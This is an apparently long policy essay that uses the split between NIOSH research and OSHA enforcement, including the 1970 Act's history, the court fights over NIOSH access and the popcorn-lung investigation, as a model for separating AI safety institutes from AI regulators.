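# Separating safety research from enforcement: NIOSH and OSHA as a model for AI safety institutes and AI regulators

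## The case for keeping research apart from enforcement

A government that regulates a hazardous industry has to find out how great the hazards are, write rules, and punish the firms that break them. Legislatures have decided differently for different industries whether the body that does the research should also write and enforce the rules. Several governments now face the same question about the institutes they set up to test artificial intelligence.

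The United States has assigned workplace safety research and enforcement to different agencies since 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, sets standards, inspects workplaces and proposes fines. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, does research. A third body hears appeals from employers who dispute a penalty, according to OSHA's (2001) history of its first thirty years. Testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats describes NIOSH as the only federal agency that researches worker safety.

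NIOSH can only recommend standards, while OSHA can issue binding ones. An employer who lets workers breathe more dust than NIOSH recommends does not break the law by that alone. But once OSHA has set a limit through public rulemaking, its inspectors can cite an employer who exceeds it and propose a fine. In 1990 Congress raised the maximum fine to $7,000 for a serious violation and $70,000 for a willful or repeated one.

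AI safety institutes look more like NIOSH than OSHA. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies that do research, help develop standards and cooperate with other institutions. Their main work is safety evaluation, which tests how an AI model behaves and what it could help someone do, such as hack computers or misuse biology. Few can order a company to do anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of governance outside the leading AI powers, found an institute or equivalent in eleven of the twenty, but no safety or evaluation institute with enforcement powers.

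### How the power to punish could distort research

The usual argument for the American arrangement is that research suffers when its findings can trigger penalties. This effect, called "enforcement pressure" here, could arise in at least three ways. The workplace examples below are invented.

Firms may withhold information from researchers who can also punish them. If a nurse at a battery plant noticed that four people on one line had developed a tremor, a researcher who could only give advice might get the medical records with a phone call. If that researcher could also fine the plant, the manager would call a lawyer first, and the lawyer would hand over only what the law requires. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) similarly worry that a company that found a dangerous new capability in its own AI model might quietly patch the model before release instead of telling the government.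 They propose a voluntary reporting hub, probably under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is a measurement agency and not a regulator.

But a research body that cannot punish companies often cannot make them give it access either. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that outsiders now examine frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A company can end this access. A legislature can partly solve the problem, at least on paper, by giving a research body the right to see records without the power to fine anyone over what they contain.

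Litigation is another way that enforcement can distort research. An agency scientist might believe that a solvent damages hearing at some concentration between 20 and 80 parts per million, though two decent studies have found no damage. Because the agency has to defend a single number in court, the final draft might give the number as 20, omit the range, and mention the two studies only in a footnote. In 1983 a National Research Council committee reported to Congress on how federal agencies judged the risks of chemicals. One chapter of its report, *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, records critics' allegation that agencies expecting a court challenge overstate the risks of what they regulate and understate the risks of what they leave alone, and that agency lawyers made this worse. The committee did not adopt the allegation as its own finding.

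Finally, an agency may defend its past decisions. An inspectorate might approve a ventilation system, only for the workers who depend on it to fall ill five years later. Investigators who work for the inspectorate would find it more comfortable to conclude that the workers left their masks off than that their colleagues approved a bad system. Because of this worry, Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, from the Transportation Department in 1974. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the department's own operations and rules affected the safety of the transportation system, and a crash might reveal deficiencies in that system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* makes a similar complaint about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigates accidents in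 which its own oversight may have played a part.

### Four premises

Even if enforcement pressure is real, it does not follow that a second agency is the cure. The whole argument for separation needs four premises:

1. The power to punish distorts research.
2. Moving the research to another body removes that distortion.
3. The separate body's findings still shape the rules.
4. The separate body can withstand pressure from elsewhere, such as budgets, politics and industry.

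These can fail independently. An institute could do careful work that no regulator uses, or work that regulators readily adopt until a new government closes the institute.

The 1983 committee took NIOSH and OSHA as its example of permanent separation by statute, so its report is a natural first check on the list. The report described at least one episode suggesting that regulating distorts research. In 1979 the Food and Drug Administration made it known that it was considering action against nitrite, a preservative, before its own scientists had been able to evaluate the critical toxicity data. Yet when the committee compared agencies, it could not show that any one structure produced better or more honest assessments. The report's closing chapter, the National Academies' *Recommendations*, adds that the survey found no clear evidence linking the influence of regulatory concerns to the degree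 of administrative separation.

NIOSH was separated from OSHA so that its scientists could judge the evidence without weighing the economic consequences. The National Academies committee found it difficult to determine whether this had worked, partly because NIOSH had no written guidelines for assessing risk. Without them, outsiders could not easily tell its scientific judgments from its policy judgments.

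A deeper objection is that moving the research may not remove the distortion. The data often cannot settle whether a study that finds a cancer risk should count for more than one that finds none, or whether there is a dose below which a carcinogen does no harm. Whoever answers such questions is making policy, wherever they work. The committee concluded that separation would merely move this policy-making to another organization, which would then have to become politically accountable. Separation does seem unlikely to free research of all policy, but a separate body might still make the same judgments with less concern for how they would hold up in court.

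The premise about shaping the rules has the weakest support. By May 1982 NIOSH had sent OSHA criteria documents on more than 90 subjects. These reports reviewed the evidence on a hazard and recommended a standard. In its first ten years OSHA issued permanent health standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rulemaking. Congress had intended the two to be closely linked. The committee blamed the gap on the difficulty of coordinating two organizations that were in different places and answered to different departments. Before 1976 OSHA had little or no say in which hazards NIOSH studied, and the two agendas did not match. The numbers probably overstate the effect of separation, since disputes over cost and feasibility also delayed OSHA's rules and would have arisen however the agencies were organized.

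Regulators may not act on research from a separate body, even when the research is good. In 1980 a panel of 16 government scientists, which operated outside the regulatory agencies, concluded that inhaling formaldehyde causes cancer in animals. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a type of foam insulation partly because of the panel's report, but OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to regulate formaldehyde. The committee thought well of the panel's work and attributed the different outcomes to other factors, including the 1980 election and the agencies' different statutes.

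There is already some evidence of outside pressure on the AI institutes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general toward national security. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the US administration stopped the government's AI testing center from publishing its assessments of models. Neither body could impose penalties, but that did not protect them from this pressure.

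### Separate in what way?

A body can be separate from a regulator by function, by department, or by its money and appointments, and these need not go together.

Separation by function means that the people who assess a hazard do not also write or enforce the rules on it, though they may share an employer. OSHA once tried this for carcinogens, with one office to assess risk and another to draft standards, but it had so few staff that the same people ended up doing both. The EPA did better by placing its Carcinogen Assessment Group in its research office, away from the daily pressures on the offices that wrote regulations.

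Putting researchers and enforcers in separate departments, as with NIOSH and OSHA, gives them different chains of command. A labor secretary cannot tell NIOSH what to find. But a president can pressure both departments, and both depend on Congress for their budgets.

Money and appointments therefore need separate attention. A presentation on the NTSB at the National Academies distinguishes the board's functional independence, which comes from being neither a regulator nor an operator, from its political independence, which rests on fixed, staggered terms and a balance between the political parties. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a panel to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems, uses a blunter test based on who can remove a member and who pays them.

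By that test, many AI evaluators outside government look less independent than their status as separate organizations suggests. Nguyen and colleagues liken companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Participants in a workshop summarized in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned against letting one organization sell services to a developer and later audit it. Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing power and access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists both as essential to an evaluation and notes that AI developers offer free credits for safety research. An institute that writes all its own tests could still rely on a developer's credits to run them.

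Evaluators also need enough time to do their work and freedom to publish the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports of developers limiting what evaluators may see and setting very short deadlines. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Disputes over what the evaluators may publish began almost immediately.

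### The case for combining the two

The main argument for a single body is that regulators and researchers need each other's knowledge. A regulator needs scientists even when another body does the research, because someone has to read the findings and judge how far to trust them. OSHA relied heavily on NIOSH in the early 1970s, then built up its own health staff, partly because a court directed it to review for itself every study behind a proposed standard. From 1976 on, both agencies assessed risks, which the National Academies committee saw as closer to duplication than to separation. Such duplication in AI could strain the supply of people able to test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, who Nguyen and colleagues think will be the scarcest resource of all.

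Critics of separation told the committee they doubted that an outside body could meet even generous deadlines. Some EPA programs did not use the agency's own Carcinogen Assessment Group, apparently in part because it took so long.

Research done apart from the regulator may also fail to answer what the regulator needs to know. To estimate how much harm a rule would prevent, an assessor has to know which rules are under consideration, and new options tend to come up during the work. The regulator has to learn from the assessor how uncertain the estimate is and which assumptions most affect it. The National Academies committee feared that complete separation would cut off this exchange, and it advised against moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies altogether. It preferred that agencies write their assessments down, follow uniform guidelines and submit to independent scientific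 review before announcing a decision. The reviewers would not bind the agency, but the agency would discuss any important criticism in public. Ten years later, D. Warner North looked back at the report in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) and also saw the remedy as a better assessment process, not new institutional arrangements.

The committee admitted that the empirical data were sparse and that it had relied on its members' own experience. It was also responding to two proposals, each for one central science panel to serve many agencies. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, had drafted one of them, and a bill in Congress would have made the other panel's findings binding on regulators. A permanent research institute devoted to a single field differs from both. The episode does show that support for separation isn't tied to one political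 side, since its advocates in 1980 included companies that thought regulators exaggerated risk.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues for combining research and enforcement in the oversight of police use of AI. It recommends one independent body that would develop the evidence on general-purpose AI in policing, decide when that evidence is sufficient, and hold regulatory authority. Without enforcement, the paper argues, the body's conditions would be only recommendations, which each police force could work around under operational pressure.

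### Earlier comparisons between NIOSH and AI safety institutes

Writers on AI governance rarely draw the comparison with NIOSH and OSHA, and no published work seems to develop it. They use other models instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a literature large enough to sort into categories, one of which covers lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) models two of its institutions on nuclear arms control. The workshop on risk modeling discussed insurers, the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories, and bodies like NIST.

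In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Nguyen and colleagues replied that such a body should keep three functions structurally and financially separate: writing safety specifications, building testing infrastructure and evaluating models. Their argument is similar to the reasoning behind NIOSH, which they do not mention.

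Sources that mention both NIOSH and AI usually describe the institute studying AI as a possible hazard to workers. CDC's *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers*, for example, suggests that AI developers and workplace safety practitioners evaluate AI systems together.

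## How the 1970 Act divided the work

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which created NIOSH and OSHA, followed three years of fighting in Washington, almost all of it about who would write and enforce the rules. There was so little argument about where to put the research that Congress may simply have left the researchers where they already were.

### A contest between two departments

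Two parts of the federal government had long studied workplace hazards. The Public Health Service opened an office of industrial hygiene in 1914, according to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a chapter of a 1985 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Bureau of Labor, a forerunner of the Labor Department, had published studies of the dusty trades since 1903.

MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* describes how the labor and health departments came to compete. In 1965 the Public Health Service, part of the health department, called for a major national program centered on itself. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, urged President Lyndon Johnson to support the idea, and in May 1966 he said publicly that the time had come to act. Both departments began drafting legislation, which a joint task force was to combine. By late 1966 the task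 force had deadlocked because the departments could not agree on which of them would run the program. If the health department had won, the researchers and the regulators would probably have ended up under the same secretary.

The deaths of uranium miners broke the deadlock. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had found dangerous levels of radiation in the mines, and with the Public Health Service it began a long-term study of the miners' health, but no agency had clear responsibility for protecting them. In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred miners had died of lung cancer and that up to a thousand more were likely to. On May 4 a council of federal agencies met to recommend a radiation limit, but split between the Atomic Energy Commission's proposal and a stricter one from the Labor Department. The next day Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz adopted the stricter limit on his own authority,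 without hearings, under a law that covered government contractors.

MacLaury, who was the Labor Department's historian, thinks this was decisive in the White House budget office's choice of the Labor Department's plan for a national program over the health department's. The episode also showed how little research can achieve alone. Scientists had been studying the miners for most of twenty years before anyone with the power to limit the radiation did so.

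Under the bill that Johnson sent to Congress in January 1968, the Labor Department would have set and enforced standards for 50 million workers, and the health department would have supplied the science. Unions supported it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which led the business opposition, objected to giving the labor secretary so much power, and the bill never came to a vote.

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a five-member board to set and enforce the standards instead. The Labor Department would only inspect workplaces, and the health department would again do the research. The Chamber of Commerce went from opposing legislation to supporting it, mainly because of the board. Unions opposed any such board and wanted the Labor Department in charge. Many Democrats and some Republicans in Congress thought a board would cause administrative confusion and would not be politically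 accountable.

In the Senate, the Colorado Republican Peter Dominick offered a substitute with two independent boards, one to issue standards and one to decide appeals. It lost by two votes. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then proposed a compromise in which the labor secretary would set the standards and a separate commission would hear employers' appeals against the department's enforcement decisions. The Senate Democrats and the Nixon administration accepted it. The House at first preferred a modified version of Nixon's bill, by 220 votes to 173 according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 383* (1970), but the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills kept the Senate's almost unchanged. Nixon signed the bill on December 29, 1970.

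### Whether Congress meant to protect the research

Johnson's bill, Nixon's bill and the final Act all gave research to the health department. This point got little attention, probably because the two sides agreed on it. MacLaury's history of the Act does not mention NIOSH. *The Origins of the OSH Act*, a chapter of a book on the politics of workplace regulation, describes the program as conventional in form and built on the assumptions of the old system. The research arrangements fit that description, since NIOSH took most of its staff from the Bureau of Occupational Safety and Health, which was already in the health department.

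The senators argued about impartiality when they debated who should write the rules. Supporters of independent boards claimed that boards would be more expert and more impartial than the labor secretary. Muskie (1970), a Democratic senator from Maine, told the Senate on November 17 that such boards had traditionally been cumbersome, inefficient and too responsive to business. He also agreed with the Senate committee that the official who enforces the rules should write them, because that official has to make them work from day to day. He did not apply this reasoning to research, although critics of separation later made a similar argument about it.

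The clearest claim that the split was deliberate came much later, in *NIOSH*, a short history that Howard (2020) wrote while directing the institute. Howard attributes the idea to Javits and gives the rationale that a research program independent of the regulatory agency could produce objective findings. The institute also credits Javits with the part of the Act that created it.

Howard cites a page of the Senate committee's report, so senators may well have given this reason at the time. But he does not quote it, and he was writing fifty years later as head of NIOSH. Javits also cannot have been the first to separate research from the regulator, since both presidents' bills had already put the two in different places. His contribution was more likely the institute itself, with a director and duties fixed in law. Until then, the health department could rename and move its occupational health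 researchers as it liked, and had done so repeatedly since the 1930s.

On this evidence, the division of 1970 came mainly from a contest over jurisdiction, though some of its supporters may also have wanted to protect science. Its adoption by Congress is therefore weak evidence that it was a good design. Congress did, however, follow the same pattern in 1977, when it moved all mine safety and health work except research and training into the Labor Department.

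### What the Act lets NIOSH do

OSHA's *OSH Act of 1970* (1970) gives the amended law as of January 2004. Section 20 makes the health secretary responsible for research into workplace hazards, and section 20(e) requires the secretary to delegate this work to NIOSH's director as far as feasible.

Much of the research is meant to produce "criteria," which describe how much of a substance is safe. Section 20(a)(3) requires the criteria to include the exposure levels at which no employee will suffer impaired health or a shorter life as a result of work. The section does not mention cost. Before planning the research, the health department must consult the Labor Department about what it needs to write standards.

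Section 22 established the institute and authorizes it to "develop and establish recommended occupational safety and health standards." The director can start this work without asking anyone, and must send each recommended standard immediately to both secretaries. Finklea (1977), then NIOSH's director, told a Senate subcommittee that, besides an exposure limit, the criteria documents carrying these recommendations covered warning labels, medical examinations, air sampling methods, engineering controls and protective equipment. Although the documents had no legal force, many companies and unions used them to control hazards.

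NIOSH is therefore only partly a standard-setting body. *Industrial Health and Safety Report* (1971), an analysis written two weeks before the Act took effect, nevertheless predicted that NIOSH's priorities would matter more in the long run than the Labor Department's power to set standards, because there would be no basis for a standard without medical evidence.

NIOSH does have some legal powers over employers. Section 20(a)(5) lets the health secretary issue regulations that require employers to measure their workers' exposure to a suspect substance and report the results, and the department must help with the extra cost if an employer asks. Section 20(b) allows the institute's investigators to inspect workplaces and question people there. Before the Act, according to Robbins (1980), in *NIOSH Testimony on OSH Act of 1970 Results*, federal health investigators had no right to enter a workplace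 and examine its records unless they agreed to keep the workplace's identity secret. NIOSH can now inspect workplaces but cannot fine employers, a combination that the AI institutes mostly lack.

However, the Act allows NIOSH's findings to reach OSHA, which can fine employers. If NIOSH finds that a substance is potentially toxic and no OSHA standard covers it, section 20(a)(6) requires NIOSH to report the finding to the labor secretary immediately. Finklea testified that NIOSH also reported the results of its health hazard evaluations, which are investigations of single workplaces, to the plant's management, employee representatives and OSHA. A cautious manager might therefore see little difference between talking to a NIOSH doctor and talking to an OSHA inspector. This weakens the second premise, that moving research to another body removes the distortion.

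Congress addressed the same worry more directly elsewhere in the Act. Section 21(d), added later, provides for state consultants who visit employers on request to advise on safety, and it requires them to work independently of any enforcement. The consultants must still report an employer who fails to correct a serious hazard within a reasonable time. An employer who requests a visit and fixes the hazards the consultants find may be exempt from most inspections for a year, an incentive for which NIOSH has no equivalent.

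### What the Act lets OSHA do

The Act gives the labor secretary the powers to regulate and enforce, which the secretary exercises through OSHA. Section 6 governs the writing of standards. For the first two years, the secretary could adopt existing federal standards and private organizations' voluntary standards without the usual public process. OSHA got its first health standards this way, about 400 in all. Finklea noted that each consisted only of an exposure limit.

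To issue a new standard, OSHA must follow section 6(b). It may first ask an advisory committee for recommendations. It then publishes a proposed rule and gives the public 30 days to comment. Anyone with an interest in the matter can file objections and ask for a hearing. Within 60 days of the end of the comment period or the hearing, OSHA must issue the rule or decide against it. Anyone a new standard may harm has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals. If workers are in grave danger, section 6(c) allows an emergency standard that takes effect immediately, and OSHA must replace it with a permanent one within six months.

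For toxic substances, section 6(b)(5) requires OSHA to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material harm over a working life. NIOSH's criteria are not limited by feasibility. The two agencies can therefore properly reach different numbers from the same evidence, because NIOSH describes a safe exposure while OSHA has to choose a limit that industry can meet.

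The Act does little to connect NIOSH and OSHA. Section 6(g) requires OSHA to give "due regard" to the health secretary's recommendations when it decides which standards to work on first. It does not create a duty to respond, which would require OSHA to act on a recommendation or publicly explain a refusal within a set time. The deadlines in section 6(b) begin only once OSHA has chosen to start work on a standard.

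Under section 6(b)(8), whenever an OSHA rule differs substantially from a private consensus standard, the secretary must publish the reasons why the rule is better. The Act does not require such an explanation when a rule differs from a NIOSH recommendation. The statute therefore gives only weak support to the third premise, that a separate body's findings still shape the rules.

The separation is also incomplete on OSHA's side, because section 20(c) lets the labor secretary commission studies, provided that the two departments cooperate to avoid duplication.

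Section 8 gives OSHA's inspectors the right to enter a workplace without delay, examine it and question people in private. OSHA can also compel witnesses to testify and employers to hand over evidence. Workers can ask for an inspection, and OSHA leaves their names off the copy of the request that the employer receives. Section 17(f) makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, to warn an employer that an inspector is coming.

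If an inspector finds a violation, OSHA issues a written citation under section 9 that describes the violation and sets a deadline for correcting it. OSHA has six months from the violation to issue the citation, and the employer must post it near where the violation happened. Section 10 then requires OSHA to tell the employer what penalty it proposes. An employer who does not contest it within 15 working days loses the right to appeal.

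Section 17 sets the limits on fines, but OSHA only proposes the amount. Section 17(j) gives the power to assess penalties to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which came out of Javits's compromise. The Commission has three members under section 12, and any decision needs two votes. Administrative law judges appointed by the chairman hear the cases first. The Commission is independent of the Labor Department, so the agency that accuses an employer does not also judge the case. This division protects employers from the enforcers but does nothing for researchers, and it is the one in the Act with the clearest evidence of deliberate bargaining.

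An employer can break the law even where no standard exists. Section 5(a)(1) requires every employer to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A NIOSH recommendation has no legal force, but if it describes a hazard, it might help OSHA show that the hazard was recognized and so contribute to a fine.

### One chemical, from first study to contested fine

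Suppose a factory starts gluing foam to chair frames with an adhesive that contains dorvane, a solvent made up for this example. After a year, several workers in the glue room begin to lose feeling in their fingers, and their union representative writes to NIOSH to ask whether dorvane is toxic at the levels they are breathing.

NIOSH sends a physician and an industrial hygienist (a specialist in measuring workplace exposures). The hygienist samples the air, and the physician examines workers who consent. They conclude that dorvane probably damages nerves and advise the factory to improve its ventilation, but the factory does not have to follow the advice. NIOSH sends its findings to the factory, the union and OSHA. Because no standard covers dorvane, NIOSH must also submit its determination to the labor secretary.

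A few sick people in one glue room are not enough to justify a national limit, so NIOSH's epidemiologists study other factories. They might give medical examinations to several hundred exposed workers and to similar people who have never handled the solvent, then compare the results. If they suspected a fatal disease, they would collect old employment records and death certificates instead, and check whether former workers had died of it more often than expected. NIOSH then reviews all the evidence in a criteria document, recommends a limit of 5 parts per million, and sends the document to the labor secretary.

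OSHA does not have to act on the document. If it does, its staff review the evidence themselves, study what controls would cost, and propose a rule. Manufacturers testify that small workshops cannot get below 10 parts per million with the ventilation they can buy. NIOSH's scientists can defend their recommended limit at the same hearing. OSHA finds that 10 is feasible but 5 is not, and issues a binding standard of 10. A trade association challenges the standard in a court of appeals, but it stays in force during the case unless the court orders otherwise.

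Later, an OSHA inspector arrives unannounced at the chair factory and measures 18 parts per million. OSHA cites the factory for a serious violation, gives it 60 days to fix the ventilation, and proposes a fine of $7,000. The owner thinks the inspector sampled the air on an unusual day, and tells OSHA within 15 working days that the factory will contest the citation.

OSHA passes the dispute to the Review Commission. One of the Commission's judges holds a hearing, where the workers may take part, and upholds the citation but cuts the fine to $4,000 because the factory is small and has a clean record. The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless one of the three commissioners calls for a review. After that, either the factory or OSHA can go to a court of appeals. If the factory is contesting the citation in good faith, the 60 days for fixing the ventilation do not begin until the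 Commission issues its final order, so the ventilation could stay unfixed throughout the case.

### Who controls the director and the money

The health secretary appoints NIOSH's director for six years, "unless previously removed" by the secretary. Section 22(b) does not require Senate approval and specifies no grounds for removal. PolicyRisk's *Title 29, Labor*, a summary of the current US Code, describes the same six-year appointment. The term is longer than a president's, so a director can outlast the administration that chose them, but only if the next secretary does not remove them.

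The Act gives the three members of the Review Commission, who rule on fines, more protection than the director of NIOSH. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent for staggered six-year terms, and section 12(b) provides for their removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Anyone who copied the 1970 design to keep research independent would have to add safeguards for the research director.

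NIOSH's place within the health department took some time to settle. In April 1971 *Industrial Health and Safety Report* listed three possibilities: a separate agency like the Food and Drug Administration, a part of the National Institutes of Health, or a part of the department's health services administration. A separate agency would have had to pay for its own personnel and payroll services, which counted against that option. In 1973 the department moved NIOSH into what are now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so its director worked under the head of a much larger agency. The Act names only the department, so section 22 does not protect NIOSH's position under the CDC.

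NIOSH gets its money through the health department's budget, and OSHA through the Labor Department's. For fiscal 1972, their first full year, the administration requested almost $25 million for OSHA and about $16 million for NIOSH. NIOSH opened on April 28, 1971 with 501 full-time positions (Jenkins and Tisdale-Pardi 2021, *Dream to Reality*). About a third of its early research was on coal mining, because a 1969 mine safety law had given it duties there too. OSHA did not regulate coal mines, so this research served a different regulator.

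NIOSH may also accept private gifts. Under section 22(e)(3), a donor can attach conditions, including that the institute spend some of its other funds on the purpose of the gift. In principle, a company could steer public research money by donating its own. The main check on this in section 22 is that the director must send the health secretary, the president and Congress a yearly statement of all public and private funds the institute has received and spent.

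## How NIOSH investigated lung disease among popcorn workers

NIOSH deals with employers most directly through health hazard evaluations, which are investigations of single workplaces. If the power to punish distorts research, and separating the two removes the distortion, employers should cooperate more readily with these investigations than with OSHA's inspections, and NIOSH should be able to report its findings more frankly. This is largely what happened in an investigation that began in 2000 at a microwave popcorn plant in Missouri. But other companies had fought NIOSH in court twenty years earlier, and the cooperation in Missouri may have had little to do with the absence of fines.

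### How a health hazard evaluation works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for Health Hazard Evaluations* (1972), still in force with amendments in August 2026, sets out how to request an evaluation from NIOSH. An employer or a union that represents the workers can ask for one. A single employee can ask with written authorization from at least two employees, though no authorization is needed in a workplace of three or fewer. Anyone who fears the employer's reaction can tell NIOSH to keep their name secret, and the employer then gets only a summary of the reasons for the request. NIOSH can turn a request down if it sees no reasonable cause for an investigation.

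If NIOSH goes ahead with an investigation, its officers may enter the workplace without delay, take samples, copy relevant records and question people in private. They may announce the visit beforehand, unless a warning would undermine the investigation. Workers can refuse to wear an air sampler or have a medical examination, and NIOSH pays for any examinations. The employer can label information a trade secret, and NIOSH must give at least 15 days' notice before removing the label.

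In its final report, NIOSH must identify each substance, give the concentrations found, and state whether the substance is harmful at those levels and why. The employer must post the report near the affected workers for 30 days or give NIOSH their addresses so that it can mail them the report. NIOSH must also send a copy to the Labor Department. If its officers suspect an imminent danger, NIOSH must inform the employer, the workers at risk, and either the Labor Department or the state's safety agency.

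### Companies that refused

In 1976 the union at a General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, asked NIOSH to find out why people who worked with wet rubber were getting skin diseases. NIOSH subpoenaed the medical records of everyone in that process. General Motors would release a worker's file only if the worker signed a consent form, and 490 of the 704 workers who received the form did not sign. The company asked a federal court to excuse it from handing over those 490 files.

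The district judge ordered General Motors to produce the files but let it delete names and addresses, which would have stopped NIOSH from following up suspected cases. Both sides appealed. General Motors argued that NIOSH had no power to issue subpoenas, but the appeals court held in *General Motors Corporation v. Director of the National Institute for Occupational Safety* (Martin, 1980) that Congress had given NIOSH this power by referring to the Labor Department's powers in the same Act. The court allowed NIOSH to have the names, provided that the district court set up safeguards for the files.

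In February 1978, a union officer complained that a solvent was causing allergic reactions at a Westinghouse plant in Trafford, Pennsylvania. NIOSH's physicians ruled out the solvent but suspected another chemical, hexahydrophthalic anhydride (HHPA). Westinghouse let them inspect the plant and gave them a list of the people then working in the area, but refused to hand over medical records. NIOSH did its own blood tests and found antibodies to HHPA in 12 of 28 workers. Without the older records, it could not tell whether those 12 already had the antibodies when they started the job.

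Westinghouse offered the records on the condition that each worker consent in writing and that the government promise in writing not to disclose the contents to third parties. The appeals court rejected both conditions in *United States of America v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (Sloviter, 1980). It noted that some workers might withhold consent because they thought their employer wanted them to. Instead, NIOSH would notify the workers and assume consent from anyone who did not object in writing. By then more than two years had passed since the union's complaint, and the case still had to go back to the district court.

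In March 1980, Keokuk Steel Castings, an Iowa foundry, refused to let NIOSH in without a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that OSHA needed a warrant to inspect a business that did not consent. When NIOSH returned with a warrant, the company set three conditions, according to *Matter of Establishment Inspection of Keokuk Steel* (Stuart, 1980). NIOSH could not interview workers privately at the plant during working hours, attach air samplers to them, or look at any records beyond those that OSHA's rules required.

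The foundry lost in both courts. It had argued that NIOSH lacked sufficient grounds for a warrant, but Ross (1981), in *In the Matter of Establishment Inspection of Keokuk Steel Castings*, wrote that a research agency did not need evidence of a violation, and that a union request naming the chemicals and describing the symptoms was enough. NIOSH's lack of an enforcement role thus helped it defend the warrant, although it had not made the foundry more willing to cooperate.

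General Motors and Westinghouse said they were protecting their workers' privacy, and the judges took the concern seriously. The opinions contain no sign that either company was really worried about OSHA. Court records also make resistance look more common than it was, because they leave out companies that opened their files. Still, some employers were willing to fight NIOSH for years, even though it could not fine them.

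### The plant in Jasper

In May 2000 a physician reported to Missouri's health department that eight people had fallen ill while working at the Gilster-Mary Lee popcorn plant in Jasper. They seemed to have bronchiolitis obliterans, a rare disease in which scarring of the small airways leaves people permanently short of breath. Four were on waiting lists for lung transplants. NIOSH's final report gives the number of sick former workers as nine, not eight.

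*Clinical Bronchiolitis Obliterans in Workers at a Microwave-Popcorn Plant* (Kreiss, Gomaa and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman who joined the plant's packaging line in October 1993, at age 40. She had never smoked and usually walked three to five miles a day. In March 1994 she began to cough, and an allergist diagnosed bronchitis, hay fever and asthma. By June she could breathe out only 30 percent of the normal volume in one second.

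The state first looked at where the sick people had worked. According to CDC's *Fixed Obstructive Lung Disease in Workers at a Microwave Popcorn Factory*, about 425 people had left the plant since 1992. Four of the roughly 13 who had mixed butter flavoring into heated oil were ill, compared with four of the roughly 276 who had worked in packaging and none of the other 136. The mixing room was the most likely source, although nothing in it was known to cause the disease.

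In August 2000 the state asked NIOSH for help. NIOSH responds to requests from employers and workers, but it also gives technical assistance to state agencies, so nobody at the plant had to make a formal request.

Kreiss and colleagues surveyed the people still working there that November. Of about 135 employees, 117 answered a questionnaire and 116 took a breathing test. The researchers compared the results with those of a national health survey, adjusting for age and smoking. They found obstructed airways in 21 workers, compared with about six expected from the national rates. Thirteen of the 21 had never smoked, compared with one expected. An inhaler significantly improved the breathing of only two of the 21, which made asthma an unlikely explanation for most of them.

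The air in the mixing room contained more than 100 volatile chemicals. The most abundant was diacetyl, which has a buttery flavor. To estimate each worker's total exposure to diacetyl, the researchers multiplied the time spent in each job by the average level in that part of the plant, and added up the results. They then divided the workers into four equal groups by exposure. In the least exposed group, 3 of 29 workers (10.3 percent) had obstructed airways, compared with 8 of 29 (27.6 percent) in the most exposed group. These numbers are small, but lung function also got steadily worse from each group to the next.

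The quality control staff fit this pattern less well. Five of the six had obstructed airways, although the air in their room contained less diacetyl on average than the air on the packaging lines. Each of them popped about 100 bags per shift in this poorly ventilated room, and the researchers thought that popping the corn might release a different mixture of chemicals. They concluded that an agent in the butter flavoring had caused the disease, and that diacetyl might be that agent or only a marker for it. Vapor from butter flavoring also damaged the airways of rats that breathed it.

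NIOSH recommended respirators for everyone in mixing and packaging while it was still investigating diacetyl. In May 2002, it publicly named the company and the town in a fact sheet (NIOSH, 2002).

An inspector looking for violations might have found nothing wrong with the air, because neither OSHA nor NIOSH had a limit for diacetyl and the dust levels were below OSHA's limits. NIOSH could investigate anyway because its job was to look for hazards that nobody had yet regulated. That is a good reason to have a research program, but OSHA could in principle run one too.

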